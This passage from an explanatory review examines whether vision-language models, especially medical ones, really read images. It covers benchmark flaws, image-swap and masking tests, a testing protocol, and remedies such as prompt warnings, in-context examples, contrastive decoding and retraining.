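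The same figures also show that GPT-5 used the images quite often. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer before and after the swap, so it can't be right both times. GPT-5's scores of 83.3% and 51.7% add up to 135%, so it must have been right both times in at least 35% of cases, and in each of those its answer changed with the image.

Not all the errors look like answers from memory, either. In one question, the original picture showed dermatomyositis, a disease of the skin and muscles. When the researchers replaced it with a picture of porphyria, four of the five models, including GPT-5, still answered dermatomyositis, and the fifth, o4-mini, chose another disease. In another question, they replaced a picture of a Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain sits too low in the skull, with one of a brain aneurysm. All five models answered Paget disease, which was wrong for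 both pictures, so they had evidently responded to the new image and misread it. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images, which came from a web search, may also have been harder than the originals.

In the last test, which used about 100 questions, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini. Reviewers found that the explanations for some correct answers relied on features that were not in the image.

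### Mirage scores

Asadi and colleagues, whose work on invented image descriptions was discussed earlier, also measured how much of a model's benchmark accuracy remains without the images. Their *mirage score* is the model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. They computed it for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, three of them medical, without telling the models that the images were missing. The models' average scores were between 70 and 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, and the medical ones were generally the highest.

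These figures need some adjustment, because the mirage score gives credit for luck. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that answers 70% of them correctly with the images and tosses a coin without them has a mirage score of 50 ÷ 70, or 71%, even though it got nothing useful from the text. A fairer measure subtracts the chance rate from both accuracies:

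adjusted score = (accuracy without images − chance) ÷ (accuracy with images − chance)

On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the first figure as a share of the second, is 71%. Subtracting the 20% expected from random guessing from both figures lowers the share to 57%, which is still high for a test of reading microscope images.

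Gemini 3 Pro seems to have depended less on the text. Later in the study, Asadi and colleagues list how many questions each model answered correctly without the images on three of the benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro's counts imply mirage scores of only 47 to 55%. These counts also conflict with the paper's statement that every model's accuracy without the images was greater than its gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without the images and gained 37 points with them. The two parts of the study may have used different runs.

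### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The model has 3 billion parameters and cannot process images, so they gave it the questions and answers without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it outscored all the leading image-reading models in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations much like the official ones.

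Alibaba released Qwen2.5-3B about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so its original training is unlikely to have included the test questions. The model must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. This is strong evidence against ReXVQA as a test of reading X-rays. It is much weaker evidence that models given the images fail to read them, since a model can read a scan well even when the wording of the question gives away the answer. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 practice questions, so they had no chance to learn the same patterns.

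### Guessing and answering as if the image were there

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without saying so. On all three benchmarks they tried, GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of the 30 academic subjects and higher in five.

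They suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the text when asked to guess, but also draws on patterns it has learned about the benchmark when it answers as if it had an image. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without the images, which supports this explanation. It remains a hypothesis, because nobody has examined what happens inside GPT-5.1, and the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, which might have affected the answers.

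Removing the questions that text-only models can solve does not catch every question a model can answer without the image. MMMU-Pro was screened this way, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro answered half of the remaining questions correctly without the images.

### B-Clean and the effect of luck

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, called B-Clean. Each model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without the images. The researchers then remove every question that any of the models got right and test all the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images. An optional step also removes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer, but the researchers skipped it when they applied B-Clean to three benchmarks with three models.

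| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |

After filtering, all three models scored close to the 20% that guessing would give on MicroVQA. The filter itself causes part of that drop, so the low scores alone don't show that the models can hardly read microscope images.

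The filter removes many questions because models guess the answers by luck. Suppose three models guess at random, independently, among five options. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.8³, or 51.2%. The filter removes the other 48.8% of questions, although their wording gave no clue to the answer. With ten models it would remove 89%. If the models tend to make the same guesses, it removes fewer, down to 20% if they always agree.

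Judging by the counts, this seems to matter most for MicroVQA. If the wording of certain questions gave away the answer, the three models should have succeeded on largely the same questions. If their successes had been independent, at each model's own success rate, 219 questions would have remained, and 240 did. The successes therefore overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance, and many of the removed questions may well need the image. The overlap was greater on the other two benchmarks. MedXpertQA-MM kept 514 questions, compared with 354 if the successes had been independent, and MMMU-Pro kept 428, compared with 251.

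B-Clean keeps only the questions that every model got wrong without the image. This selection can lower scores, whereas removing questions at random would not. For example, a model might read 30% of the images correctly and otherwise give the answer it would give without the image, which is right 44% of the time. It would score about 61% on the full benchmark (30% plus 44% of the remaining 70%), but only 30% on the cleaned benchmark, where its no-image answer is always wrong.

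If a model either reads an image or doesn't, 30% is the figure we wanted, because it is the share of images the model reads. This is less true of a model that sensibly combines partial evidence from the image with what is usual. B-Clean leaves only cases in which the usual answer is misleading, so the cleaned score understates how well such a model would do on a normal mix of cases.

Asadi and colleagues accept part of this, saying that the cleaned scores are only good for comparing the models used in the filtering, and that a new model requires filtering again. Testers could reduce the role of luck by asking each question several times with the options in a different order, and removing the question only if a model is right every time. A model that guesses at random would be right all three times in 0.8% of cases if asked three times, compared with 20% if asked once. This would not help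 if the model keeps making the same lucky guess.

### Repairing the questions instead of deleting them

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated which features of a question reveal the answer. They examined 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks, including the NEJM and *JAMA* sets, and tested open models in 13 configurations. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the complete question, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options.

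This is partly because question writers often make the correct option longer and more precise than the others. In 306 such questions, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite the options to remove the difference, while keeping the image, the question and the correct answer. A larger panel of models then answered both versions 20 times. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points. The models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often, so the errors shifted towards the rewritten options. The researchers also repaired questions whose wrong options contained giveaway words such as "always" and "never", which lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points when they repaired questions in which only the correct option mentioned something like a location or direction.

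This is better evidence than a drop in accuracy alone, because each question serves as its own comparison. The rewriting may still have made some wrong options more medically plausible, which would make a question harder even for a model that reads the image. Reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled repairs medically valid.

The images can also give away answers. An arrow pointing at a tumour shows the model where to look, and sometimes reveals that there is something to find. When Wang and colleagues erased such marks from 200 images, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.8 points for one of the Qwen models, though it hardly changed for some other models. A model that uses an arrow is using the image, but not in the way the benchmark is supposed to test. Printed text can give away the answer more directly. The researchers found 65 cases in which words in the image revealed or strongly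 suggested it.

They then built MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions chosen from 4,432 candidates after filtering and repair. Without the images, the models scored 5.2% on it, far below the roughly 20% that guessing would give. As with B-Clean, the selection probably favoured questions whose text leads models to the wrong answer, not just questions whose text gives no clues.

The models scored 26.6% with the image and the full question, and slightly higher, 28.5%, with the image and the options but no question text. Misreading the images explains only some of the wrong answers. When the researchers classified 70 errors by main cause, 15 were failures to understand the image, 21 were failures of reasoning, and 29 came from problems in the questions or data. Filtering for questions that models get wrong also collects questions that are badly written or wrongly marked.

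### Can heatmaps show that the model looked in the right place?

A developer might answer these doubts with heatmaps, the coloured overlays described earlier, which auditors can check against the areas that radiologists have marked.

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared heatmaps from four models with radiologists' marks, using three public collections of chest X-rays and an additional group of patients with collapsed lungs. The Russian article *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026) reports that, on typical cases, the heatmaps matched the marks no better than a template based on average anatomy, which highlights the same place on every X-ray. When the finding was in an unusual place or looked unusual, two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, did highlight areas that depended on the individual image.

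Fluid around the lungs, for example, usually collects at the bottom. A template that always colours the bottom of the lungs will match most of the marks radiologists make for fluid, and so will a model that has read the X-ray. Because both do well on typical cases, the result doesn't prove that the models ignored typical X-rays. The unusual cases suggest that MAIRA-2 and MedGemma used the images at least some of the time.

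According to The New Indian Express, the models located disease less well when the researchers removed diagnostic information, and Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggested that a model may diagnose first and then place the heatmap to fit. The two radiologists in the study preferred MedGemma's heatmaps, although MAIRA-2's overlapped more with the marked areas. Overlap also doesn't fully capture usefulness, because a broader highlight can be more useful to a doctor who wants to see how far a disease has spread.

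*Attention Without Grounding* reported a worse result from a similar comparison. The models' attention never overlapped more with the area radiologists had marked than with a shifted or randomly placed area. The results may differ because the studies used different models and different ways of making the heatmaps.

Developers report much better figures. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a radiology model's hit rate as 90.2% on chest X-rays and 78.7% on images of bones and joints. The model's heatmaps also change when the question changes, which is good evidence that they depend on the question. It is harder to tell from a hit rate whether they depend on the patient, because a template might also score well on chest X-rays, where each disease has its usual places. Broad highlights also make hits easier, and in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large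 Vision Language Models* (2026), all the models compared tended to highlight a whole lung when the evidence was one small nodule.

Asking a model to point to the disease has the same weakness. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar et al., 2026) found that GPT-5 located findings on chest X-rays correctly 49.7% of the time, compared with 59.9% for a network built for the task and 80.1% for radiologists. Most of GPT-5's wrong locations were anatomically plausible, as one would expect if it relied on where a disease usually occurs and couldn't quite identify the location in the image.

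### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

A more direct approach is to change the image and see whether the answer changes when it should. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), using eight open systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For questions such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the same and, separately, with one from a patient for whom it was the opposite. A model that reads X-rays well should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second.

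As controls, two language models received only the question, and a simple classifier received only the image. The table gives the results for six systems and one of the text-only controls. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of a system's accuracy on patients who have the finding and its accuracy on those who don't, so always answering "yes" scores 50%.

| System | Correct answers kept, same finding | Correct answers changed, opposite finding | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed |
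|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 82.3% | 59.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 61.0% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 57.4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 86.4% | 15.0% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma 27B, text only | 100% | 0% | 53.0% |

Whenever LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered a question, it said "yes", whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it was reversed, so its changes had little to do with the disease. Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma 1.5 clearly used the images, but failed to change about half of their correct answers when those answers should have changed.

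Weak vision, rather than memory, may explain much of that half. The image-only classifier never receives the question's wording and has no language model to supply expectations, yet it also kept about 40% of its correct answers after the opposite swap, because it often misreads X-rays. The other three did only somewhat worse.

In another common test, researchers cover the part of the image that matters. When Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area that radiologists had marked, the classifier changed only 6.3% of its correct answers, compared with 17.5 to 33.5% for Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma 1.5. The classifier's only input is the image, so it must have used evidence outside the marked area. A system that keeps its answer when the area is covered may therefore still be using the image.

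An ordinary accuracy score would have hidden most of this. Over all the questions, the text-only MedGemma scored 55.3%, higher than both LLaVA-Med and Mistral Small 4. It scored 91.8% on a block of 452 questions where every patient had the finding, beating Gemma by 4.5 points, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. The models' confidence didn't help either, because it was no higher when a correct answer depended on the marked area.

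### Are the models at fault, or the benchmarks?

Gu and colleagues mainly blame the benchmarks, which they say reward test-taking tricks. Wang and colleagues also focus on the questions, and stress that their results do not mean models never use images. Asadi and colleagues criticise both the benchmarks and the models. They argue that a model that has properly learned to use images should ask for a missing one, and that training may have taught models to take the shortest route to an answer.

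High benchmark scores are weak evidence that a model has read the image. A text-only model can't see X-rays, so when one beats radiologists at interpreting them, the test must be flawed. Other benchmarks have different defects, such as answer options of unequal length or a block of questions that all have the same answer.

It's harder to fault the models on the same evidence. The prompts for most of these tests demanded an answer. Asadi and colleagues told the models "You MUST select exactly one answer", and Gu and colleagues told them to reply only with an option. A model that guesses when it has to answer isn't necessarily bad at reading X-rays. A model that could guess the answer may also still check the image. GPT-5 scored almost 29 points higher with the images on the 175 NEJM questions, which it could not have done by ignoring them.

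Still, there is separate evidence against the models. LLaVA-Med gave the same answer for every patient. In the tests on unusual anatomy and altered counts described earlier, models often reported what is usual when the picture plainly showed something else, which badly written answer options can't explain. The benchmarks and the models are therefore both at fault. A high score without images is evidence only against the benchmark, so to show that a model is ignoring images, one has to change the image and find that the answer stays the same.

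A better benchmark would not necessarily lower every model's score, and a model that scores lower on a filtered benchmark is not necessarily worse. In the B-Clean results, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score did not fall on MMMU-Pro but fell by about two thirds on MicroVQA.

### A test protocol

A hospital or company that wants to know whether a model reads its images can combine these methods, starting with the cheapest.

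Testers should first withhold the images from a sample of their own questions and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. They should also run a version that tells the model the image is missing, because the two can give different results. If accuracy without the images is well above chance, part of the ordinary score doesn't depend on them, but the model may still use the images when it has them. A large drop in accuracy when the images are withheld is reassuring but not conclusive, because the model may use an image only to recognise the body part or product and then answer with what is usual for it.

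Next, they should swap the images, using both kinds of swap from the X-ray study. If the model's answers change when the correct answer changes, and mostly stay the same when it doesn't, the model is getting relevant information from the image. The second kind of swap is essential because Mistral Small 4's answers also changed but did not follow the finding. However, a swap can't show which part of the image changed the answer. For instance, sick patients are more often X-rayed lying in bed, so a model might respond to the type of X-ray rather than the lungs. Matching the replacement images on such features helps, and Lotfinia and colleagues found that their main groups stayed the same when they did so.

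The third step is to collect unusual cases and match each with an ordinary one that has the same question and similar image quality, such as a hand with six fingers and a hand with five. This is the best test for prior-driven answers. If a model does well on the ordinary cases but gives the usual answer on the unusual ones, it is probably answering from memory. Scattered wrong answers suggest poor vision. These cases don't measure how often the model will be wrong in daily use, and choosing cases that some model has already failed would exaggerate the failure rate, as in SABRE-Prior.

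Then comes abstention, which most benchmarks score as a wrong answer. One simple alternative is to give one point for a correct answer, none for declining, and take away a penalty *c* for a wrong one. If a model's guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing gains on average:

p − (1 − p) × c

Guessing at random among five options loses points on average when the penalty for a wrong answer, *c*, is above 0.25. GPT-5 was right 37.7% of the time without the images, so the penalty has to be above about 0.6 for its answers to lose points on average. With a penalty of one, GPT-5 would score −43 on the 175 questions, from 66 right and 109 wrong answers. GPT-4o would score close to zero if it declined nearly all the questions it didn't get right.

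Testers must tell the model that it may decline to answer. They also need to include good images, or a model that always declines would look perfect. Gemma 4 26B did well on this comparison in the X-ray study, declining every question about a finding when there was no image but only 53 of the 2,548 questions when it had the right one. Testers should also try irrelevant images. Given random noise instead of an X-ray, Gemma declined fewer than half of the questions and answered "no" to the rest. Declining when it should shows that a model can detect missing evidence, but not that it reads the evidence when it's there.

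Finally, people with the relevant skills should answer the same questions with the same images. If they fail too, the image may not contain the answer, or the answer key may be wrong. In the X-ray study, two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%, so the X-rays held much more information than the systems used. It also helps to have people answer some of the questions without the images. If clinicians still do well, the questions are too easy to answer from the text, which is enough to explain a model's success on them. Comparing a model with people can't show how the model reached its answers. The text-only model outscored radiologists on ReXVQA, and only someone who knew that it had no access to the X-rays could tell that the comparison was meaningless.

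## Which remedies make models rely more on the image?

Several remedies help, but most raise accuracy on unusual pictures by only a few points, and some of the stronger ones make models worse at ordinary tasks. Most pictures are ordinary, so a remedy that only taught a model to expect oddities would do well on a test full of unusual pictures and badly almost everywhere else. The gains reported below all come from fixed sets of test images, so nobody yet knows how much these remedies would help in a hospital, a factory or an app for blind people.

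Ma and colleagues compared eight remedies on one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The table lists them roughly from least to most resource-intensive. The first results column gives accuracy on pictures of rare but possible scenes, counting only questions that the model got wrong without the image. The other two give accuracy on exam-style questions (MMMU-Pro) and ordinary photographs (RealWorldQA). The researchers ran these two tests only on the original model and the retrained ones.

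| Remedy | Rare scenes | Exam questions | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 55.9% | 71.5% |
| Tell the model to focus on the image | 53.0% | – | – |
| Tell it to reason step by step | 43.1% | – | – |
| Increase attention to the whole image | 52.1% | – | – |
| Contrastive decoding | 55.5% | – | – |
| Contrast with a text-only run, plus more attention | 55.2% | – | – |
| Retrain with a penalty on answers the model would give to an empty image | 61.9% | 41.9% | 53.1% |
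| Retrain to prefer answers based on the image | 57.3% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| Retrain on facts about rare cases | 59.0% | 56.8% | 71.7% |

### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest remedy to apply is an extra sentence in the prompt. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some images had been altered and told them to count only what they saw. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points on average, and the share of answers that gave the usual count fell by 4.8 points. Accuracy on normal pictures hardly changed.

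A warning about rare anatomy helped most medical models too. Mayer and colleagues told eight models to answer only from the scan and warned them that it might show a rare case. Accuracy on unusual anatomy rose by 4 to 14 points in seven of them and fell by 6 points in the eighth, GLM-4.5V. A similar prompt that told models to ignore "population biases" did not help, so mentioning rare anatomy seems to matter. The researchers tried nine more prompts on three of the models, but none closed the accuracy gap between usual and unusual anatomy. One prompt asked the model to describe the image before answering, and another asked it to reason in German, in case its bias toward usual anatomy was tied to English text.

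Allowing models to answer "Unsure" made little difference. They gave that answer for 2.5% of the unusual images and 3.1% of the usual ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick never gave it.

A warning may improve a model's score only by changing which answer it favors in advance, so a better score doesn't prove that the model is relying more on the image. Mayer and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be. They told models that an image probably showed atypical anatomy, named an unusual answer, and asked for a different answer only if the image gave direct evidence for it. For the unusual images, the answer they named was correct.

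| Model | Unusual anatomy, before and after | Usual anatomy, before and after | Average of the two, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44%, 95% | 80%, 42% | 62%, 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40%, 82% | 81%, 43% | 61%, 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41%, 50% | 67%, 57% | 54%, 54% |

Average accuracy barely changed, even though the prompt contained the right answer for half the images. If one patient in 100 had unusual anatomy, this prompt would cut GPT-5's overall accuracy from about 80% to 43%. The prompt is not a practical remedy because it requires knowing the answer in advance. But a referral letter that mentions a suspected variant might unintentionally have a similar effect.

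### Longer reasoning

Reasoning before answering takes more time and computing power, and it doesn't always help. As described earlier, it raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points in models with a built-in reasoning mode but lowered accuracy in a model without one.

More reasoning barely changed accuracy on unusual anatomy. Mayer and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at three levels of reasoning, with limits from 1,024 to 24,576 tokens for Gemini and Claude. Each model's accuracy on unusual anatomy varied by only 1 to 4 points, and more reasoning was not consistently better. GPT-5's accuracy on usual anatomy rose by about 6 points from the lowest level to the highest, so more reasoning mainly helped it with images it already handled well. Mayer and colleagues point out that reasoning cannot recover a detail the model never extracted from the image.

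Vo and colleagues compared how long models reasoned about altered pictures with how often they were right. On part of their test, accuracy rose to about 40% as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then fell. The models set their own reasoning length and may have reasoned longer on harder questions, which could explain part of the fall. The share of usual answers kept dropping even as accuracy fell, so the longest reasoning tended to end in some other wrong answer. One model skipped reasoning on 36% of the questions, perhaps because it was already confident of the usual answer.

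### Worked examples in the prompt

A user can also show the model a few solved examples before asking the question. This is called *in-context learning*, and it leaves the model unchanged. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with up to 32 examples. One example might show a five-legged dog with the answer "5", and another might show a parrot with the answer "2".

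They used five tasks: counting animals' legs, naming animals' colours, naming the shapes of traffic signs, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. Their main set had 650 normal pictures and 510 that contradicted what is usual. Where possible, the examples covered all the answers equally and included as many normal pictures as unusual ones, so a model could not score well by copying the most common answer. With 16 examples, accuracy changed as follows:

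| Model and task | Unusual pictures | Normal pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, all tasks | +15.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, all tasks | +27.2 points | +2.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, counting only | +32.6 points | −7.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, counting only | +29.4 points | −6.3 points |

These are the largest gains of any remedy here that leaves the model unchanged, and across all the tasks together the losses on normal pictures are small. In counting, however, the examples bring a gain of 32.6 points on unusual pictures and a loss of 7.0 on normal ones, so they improve the overall result only if more than about 18% of the pictures are unusual. The break-even point for the larger model is nearly the same. The examples would therefore help someone checking pictures already suspected of being odd, but not someone counting legs in ordinary photographs, who would do better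 without them.

Half the examples showed unusual pictures, so part of the gain may come from models becoming more likely to give unusual answers, as with the reversed prompt on anatomy. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy on normal pictures would then have fallen much further. The researchers also found that, with examples, models paid less attention to parts of the image that suggested the animal's identity and more to parts that showed what the question was about. In a separate test without examples, blocking the identity-related parts while the model answered raised Qwen3-VL-32B's counting accuracy by 14.2 points, more than blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts did. This is further evidence that recognising the animal leads models to give its usual count.

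The examples seem to help a model use a skill it already has rather than learn a new one. Wang and colleagues found smaller gains for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. They also tested counting on 450 pictures of plain shapes, with 8 to 16 shapes in each and no animal to suggest an answer. Examples raised accuracy at some counts and lowered it at others, such as 10 and 15. Small models gained little on any task, and their answers hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the labels on the examples, so they were mostly learning the answer format.

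Two earlier results were less encouraging. Vo and colleagues gave models examples of altered pictures, such as pumas with five legs, and found no benefit. Some of the reasoning models replied that the examples looked wrong. Mayer and colleagues gave three models one usual and one unusual scan before each question, which did not close the gap either. Two examples may be too few, and examples cannot bring out an ability to read scans that a model lacks. But neither explanation fits the puma result especially well, and the studies also used different models.

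Examples also make the prompt longer. Gemma 3 uses 256 tokens per image, so 16 pictures add 4,096 tokens to every question, plus the accompanying text. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could store the processed examples for reuse or train the model on them.

### Crops and close-ups

If a small detail, such as a fifth leg, covers only a few image tokens, enlarging it should help. Some VLMs can already crop and zoom. *Seeing What Is Actually There* tested whether VLMs do better when someone else chooses the right area. The researchers altered objects, logos and body parts, and made MRI images in which the tumour came from a different type of scan than the surrounding brain. They gave eight models an enlarged view of the altered part. The prompts also mentioned what is usual, which made the test harder than most real questions.

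A crop raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points, and a panel with a zoomed view raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8 points. Even with the better of these two views for each model, the six open models' accuracy changed by only −5.7 to +0.5 points. On average, a crop raised accuracy on common objects by 4.4 points, but every enlarged view lowered accuracy on counting by at least 3.1 points. The zoomed view raised accuracy on the MRI pictures by 5.3 points, although the share of unclear answers also rose by 5.2 points.

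Showing the normal picture beside the altered one worked better for most models, much as a reference photograph can in factory inspection. Accuracy rose in seven of the eight, by up to 11.4 points, but fell by 8 points in Gemma 3 12B.

The researchers cropped around changes they had made themselves and measured the effect of the close-ups only on altered pictures. In practice, the model has to decide that it needs a closer look and then find the right place. A strong prior can keep it from taking the look that might have corrected its answer. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini could crop and zoom, but it used its tools for only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 23.2% to 25.1%.

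Hiding the surroundings can help more than enlarging the detail. Vo and colleagues removed or changed the backgrounds, for example by isolating a logo from its car, and average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. Blurring the surroundings, as in CounterCount, helped much less. Both methods require someone to know which part of the picture matters. They could also make ordinary pictures harder to interpret, since a model has to recognise a dog before it can use what it has learned about dogs to infer a hidden leg.

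### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding changes how the model chooses its words. Before a model writes a word, it gives each candidate a score, called a *logit*, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Contrastive decoding calculates these scores twice, once with the real image and once with a damaged copy, and combines them:

score = (1 + α) × logit(real image) − α × logit(damaged image)

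The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that a model is looking at the five-legged dog and α is 1.

| Answer | Logit, real image | Logit, damaged image | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2 × 3.0 − 3.0 = 3.0 |
| Five | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 1.0 = 4.0 |

On the real image alone, "four" scores higher than "five". Damaging the image doesn't lower the score for "four", so that score doesn't depend on the lost detail. The score for "five" does depend on it. In this example, "five" has the higher combined score whenever α is above one third.

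The method is closely related to the weighted form of Bayes' rule described at the start. Suppose the damaged copy leaves only the prior. The real image's logit is then the prior plus the evidence from the image, and the formula becomes:

score = prior + (1 + α) × image evidence

Setting α to 1 doubles the weight of the evidence from the image. This is exactly the right correction for a model that gave the image half the weight it should have. It doesn't help a model that never detected the fifth leg, because there is no evidence to double. It also makes a model that already weighed the image correctly rely on it too much, so the model might report a shadow that looks slightly like a leg as a leg.

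The damage also has to hide the legs while leaving the dog recognisable. If the copy is so blurred that the model no longer recognises a dog, the logit for "four" will fall too. If it falls to 1.0, the combined score for "four" becomes 5.0, and the model gives the usual answer again.

In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, contrastive decoding raised accuracy on rare scenes by about 4 points. It runs the model twice for every word. It also requires access to the logits, so users of the leading commercial models generally can't add it themselves.

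### Masking one region of an X-ray at a time

Category-Wise Contrastive Decoding (CWCD), a version by Mingchen Gao and colleagues for writing chest X-ray reports, hides only the relevant part of the X-ray, according to a University at Buffalo news release (Page, 2026).

An enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs often occur together, because heart failure can cause both. A model that has learned this may report fluid whenever it detects an enlarged heart, even if the lungs are clear. The risk grows as its report gets longer, since the model relies more on what it has already written.

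CWCD divides the report into eight parts, such as the heart, lungs and abdomen, and writes each separately. For each part, it compares the model's predictions for the full X-ray with its predictions for a copy with that region masked. If the model still predicts fluid when the lungs are hidden, the prediction probably came from an enlarged heart or from the wording of the report, and CWCD makes that finding less likely to appear.

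According to Page, CWCD produced more accurate reports than LLaVA-Rad, MAIRA-2 and other leading radiology models on public collections of X-rays, with fewer incorrect findings. The researchers found that each component helped and that combining them gave the largest gain. This is encouraging because the models had to write whole reports from real X-rays. But a higher average doesn't show how well the method handles rare cases. The earlier tests with blacked-out X-rays also suggest that the evidence for a finding sometimes lies partly outside the expected region, and in those cases CWCD might suppress a correct finding.

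The method is slow because the model has to make several passes for every word in each of the eight parts. The researchers also used a language model to rearrange the training reports into this format, which may have introduced errors. They describe the project as exploratory and not ready for clinical use.

### Directing attention inside the model

Engineers with access to a model's internal values can make it pay more attention to part of an image. Alzahrani and colleagues doubled or tripled the weight on the parts to be counted before the model rescaled its attention to add up to one. Tripling the weight on parts that received 2% of the attention would raise their share to 5.8%. In some versions, the researchers also blocked the rest of the image.

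They made this change only in the 5 to 10% of attention heads that already focused most on the relevant parts. The gains averaged 3.3 points, ranging from 0.9 in Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model before the change, to 5.8 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

The gain would probably be smaller in a working product, because the researchers had marked the relevant parts of the image by hand. Without such marks, an engineer can only increase the model's attention to the whole image, which raised accuracy by less than a point in the comparison by Ma and colleagues.

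### Retraining the model

Retraining takes more computation at first but adds none to each answer. Its main danger is that a model may lose useful knowledge along with the tendency to answer from memory. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, penalising the answers a model would give to an empty image produced the best accuracy on rare scenes, 61.9%. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 71.5% to 53.1%, a loss that would far outweigh the gain for almost any user.

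Their own method, Model-Aware Prior Softening (MAPS), avoids most of this damage. It teaches the model about exceptions instead of punishing it for knowing the rule:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a question with ten possible answers for each everyday expectation, such as that water flows downward.
2. The model being trained answers without an image. The researchers keep the expectations for which it gives one answer a probability above 90%.
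3. For each of these, Claude writes 20 sentences about rare but real exceptions, such as a magic show in which water seems to flow upward.
4. The researchers train the model on these sentences.

Weakening a model's prior can be enough to change its answer. In the first example of the five-legged dog, the prior favoured "four" by 999 to 1 and the evidence favoured "five" by 100 to 1. If training on exceptions reduced the prior to 50 to 1, "five" would be twice as likely as "four", even if the model's vision did not improve.

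MAPS raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on rare scenes from 51.3% to 59.0%, while the model's scores on four general benchmarks stayed within 2 points of the original. The method also raised the accuracy of six other models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, by 3.6 to 8.2 points, and none of their general scores changed by more than 0.9 points.

Lowering the threshold from 90% to 50% raised accuracy on rare scenes slightly, to 60.9%, but reduced accuracy on the exam questions to 50.9%. The researchers attribute the drop to softening many expectations that the model did not hold strongly.

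It is less clear whether MAPS makes the model use the image more. The image's average effect on the odds of the right answer also grew, from 10.6 to 18.8 on a natural-log scale, which softening the prior shouldn't cause by itself. Either the image now influences the answer more, or the model has become more confident in whatever it answers when it has an image.

The test also suits the method, because Claude wrote both the everyday expectations behind the test and the training sentences, although the researchers kept the contents separate. They leave open whether the method would work for specialist knowledge. A hospital could try it with sentences about horseshoe kidneys and extra ureters, but a model that can't make out a fused kidney on a scan would still fail. Mayer and colleagues suggest adding scans of rare variants to the training data, which might help with both problems, but they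 have not tested this and note that such scans are scarce.

### Rewarding the model for using the image

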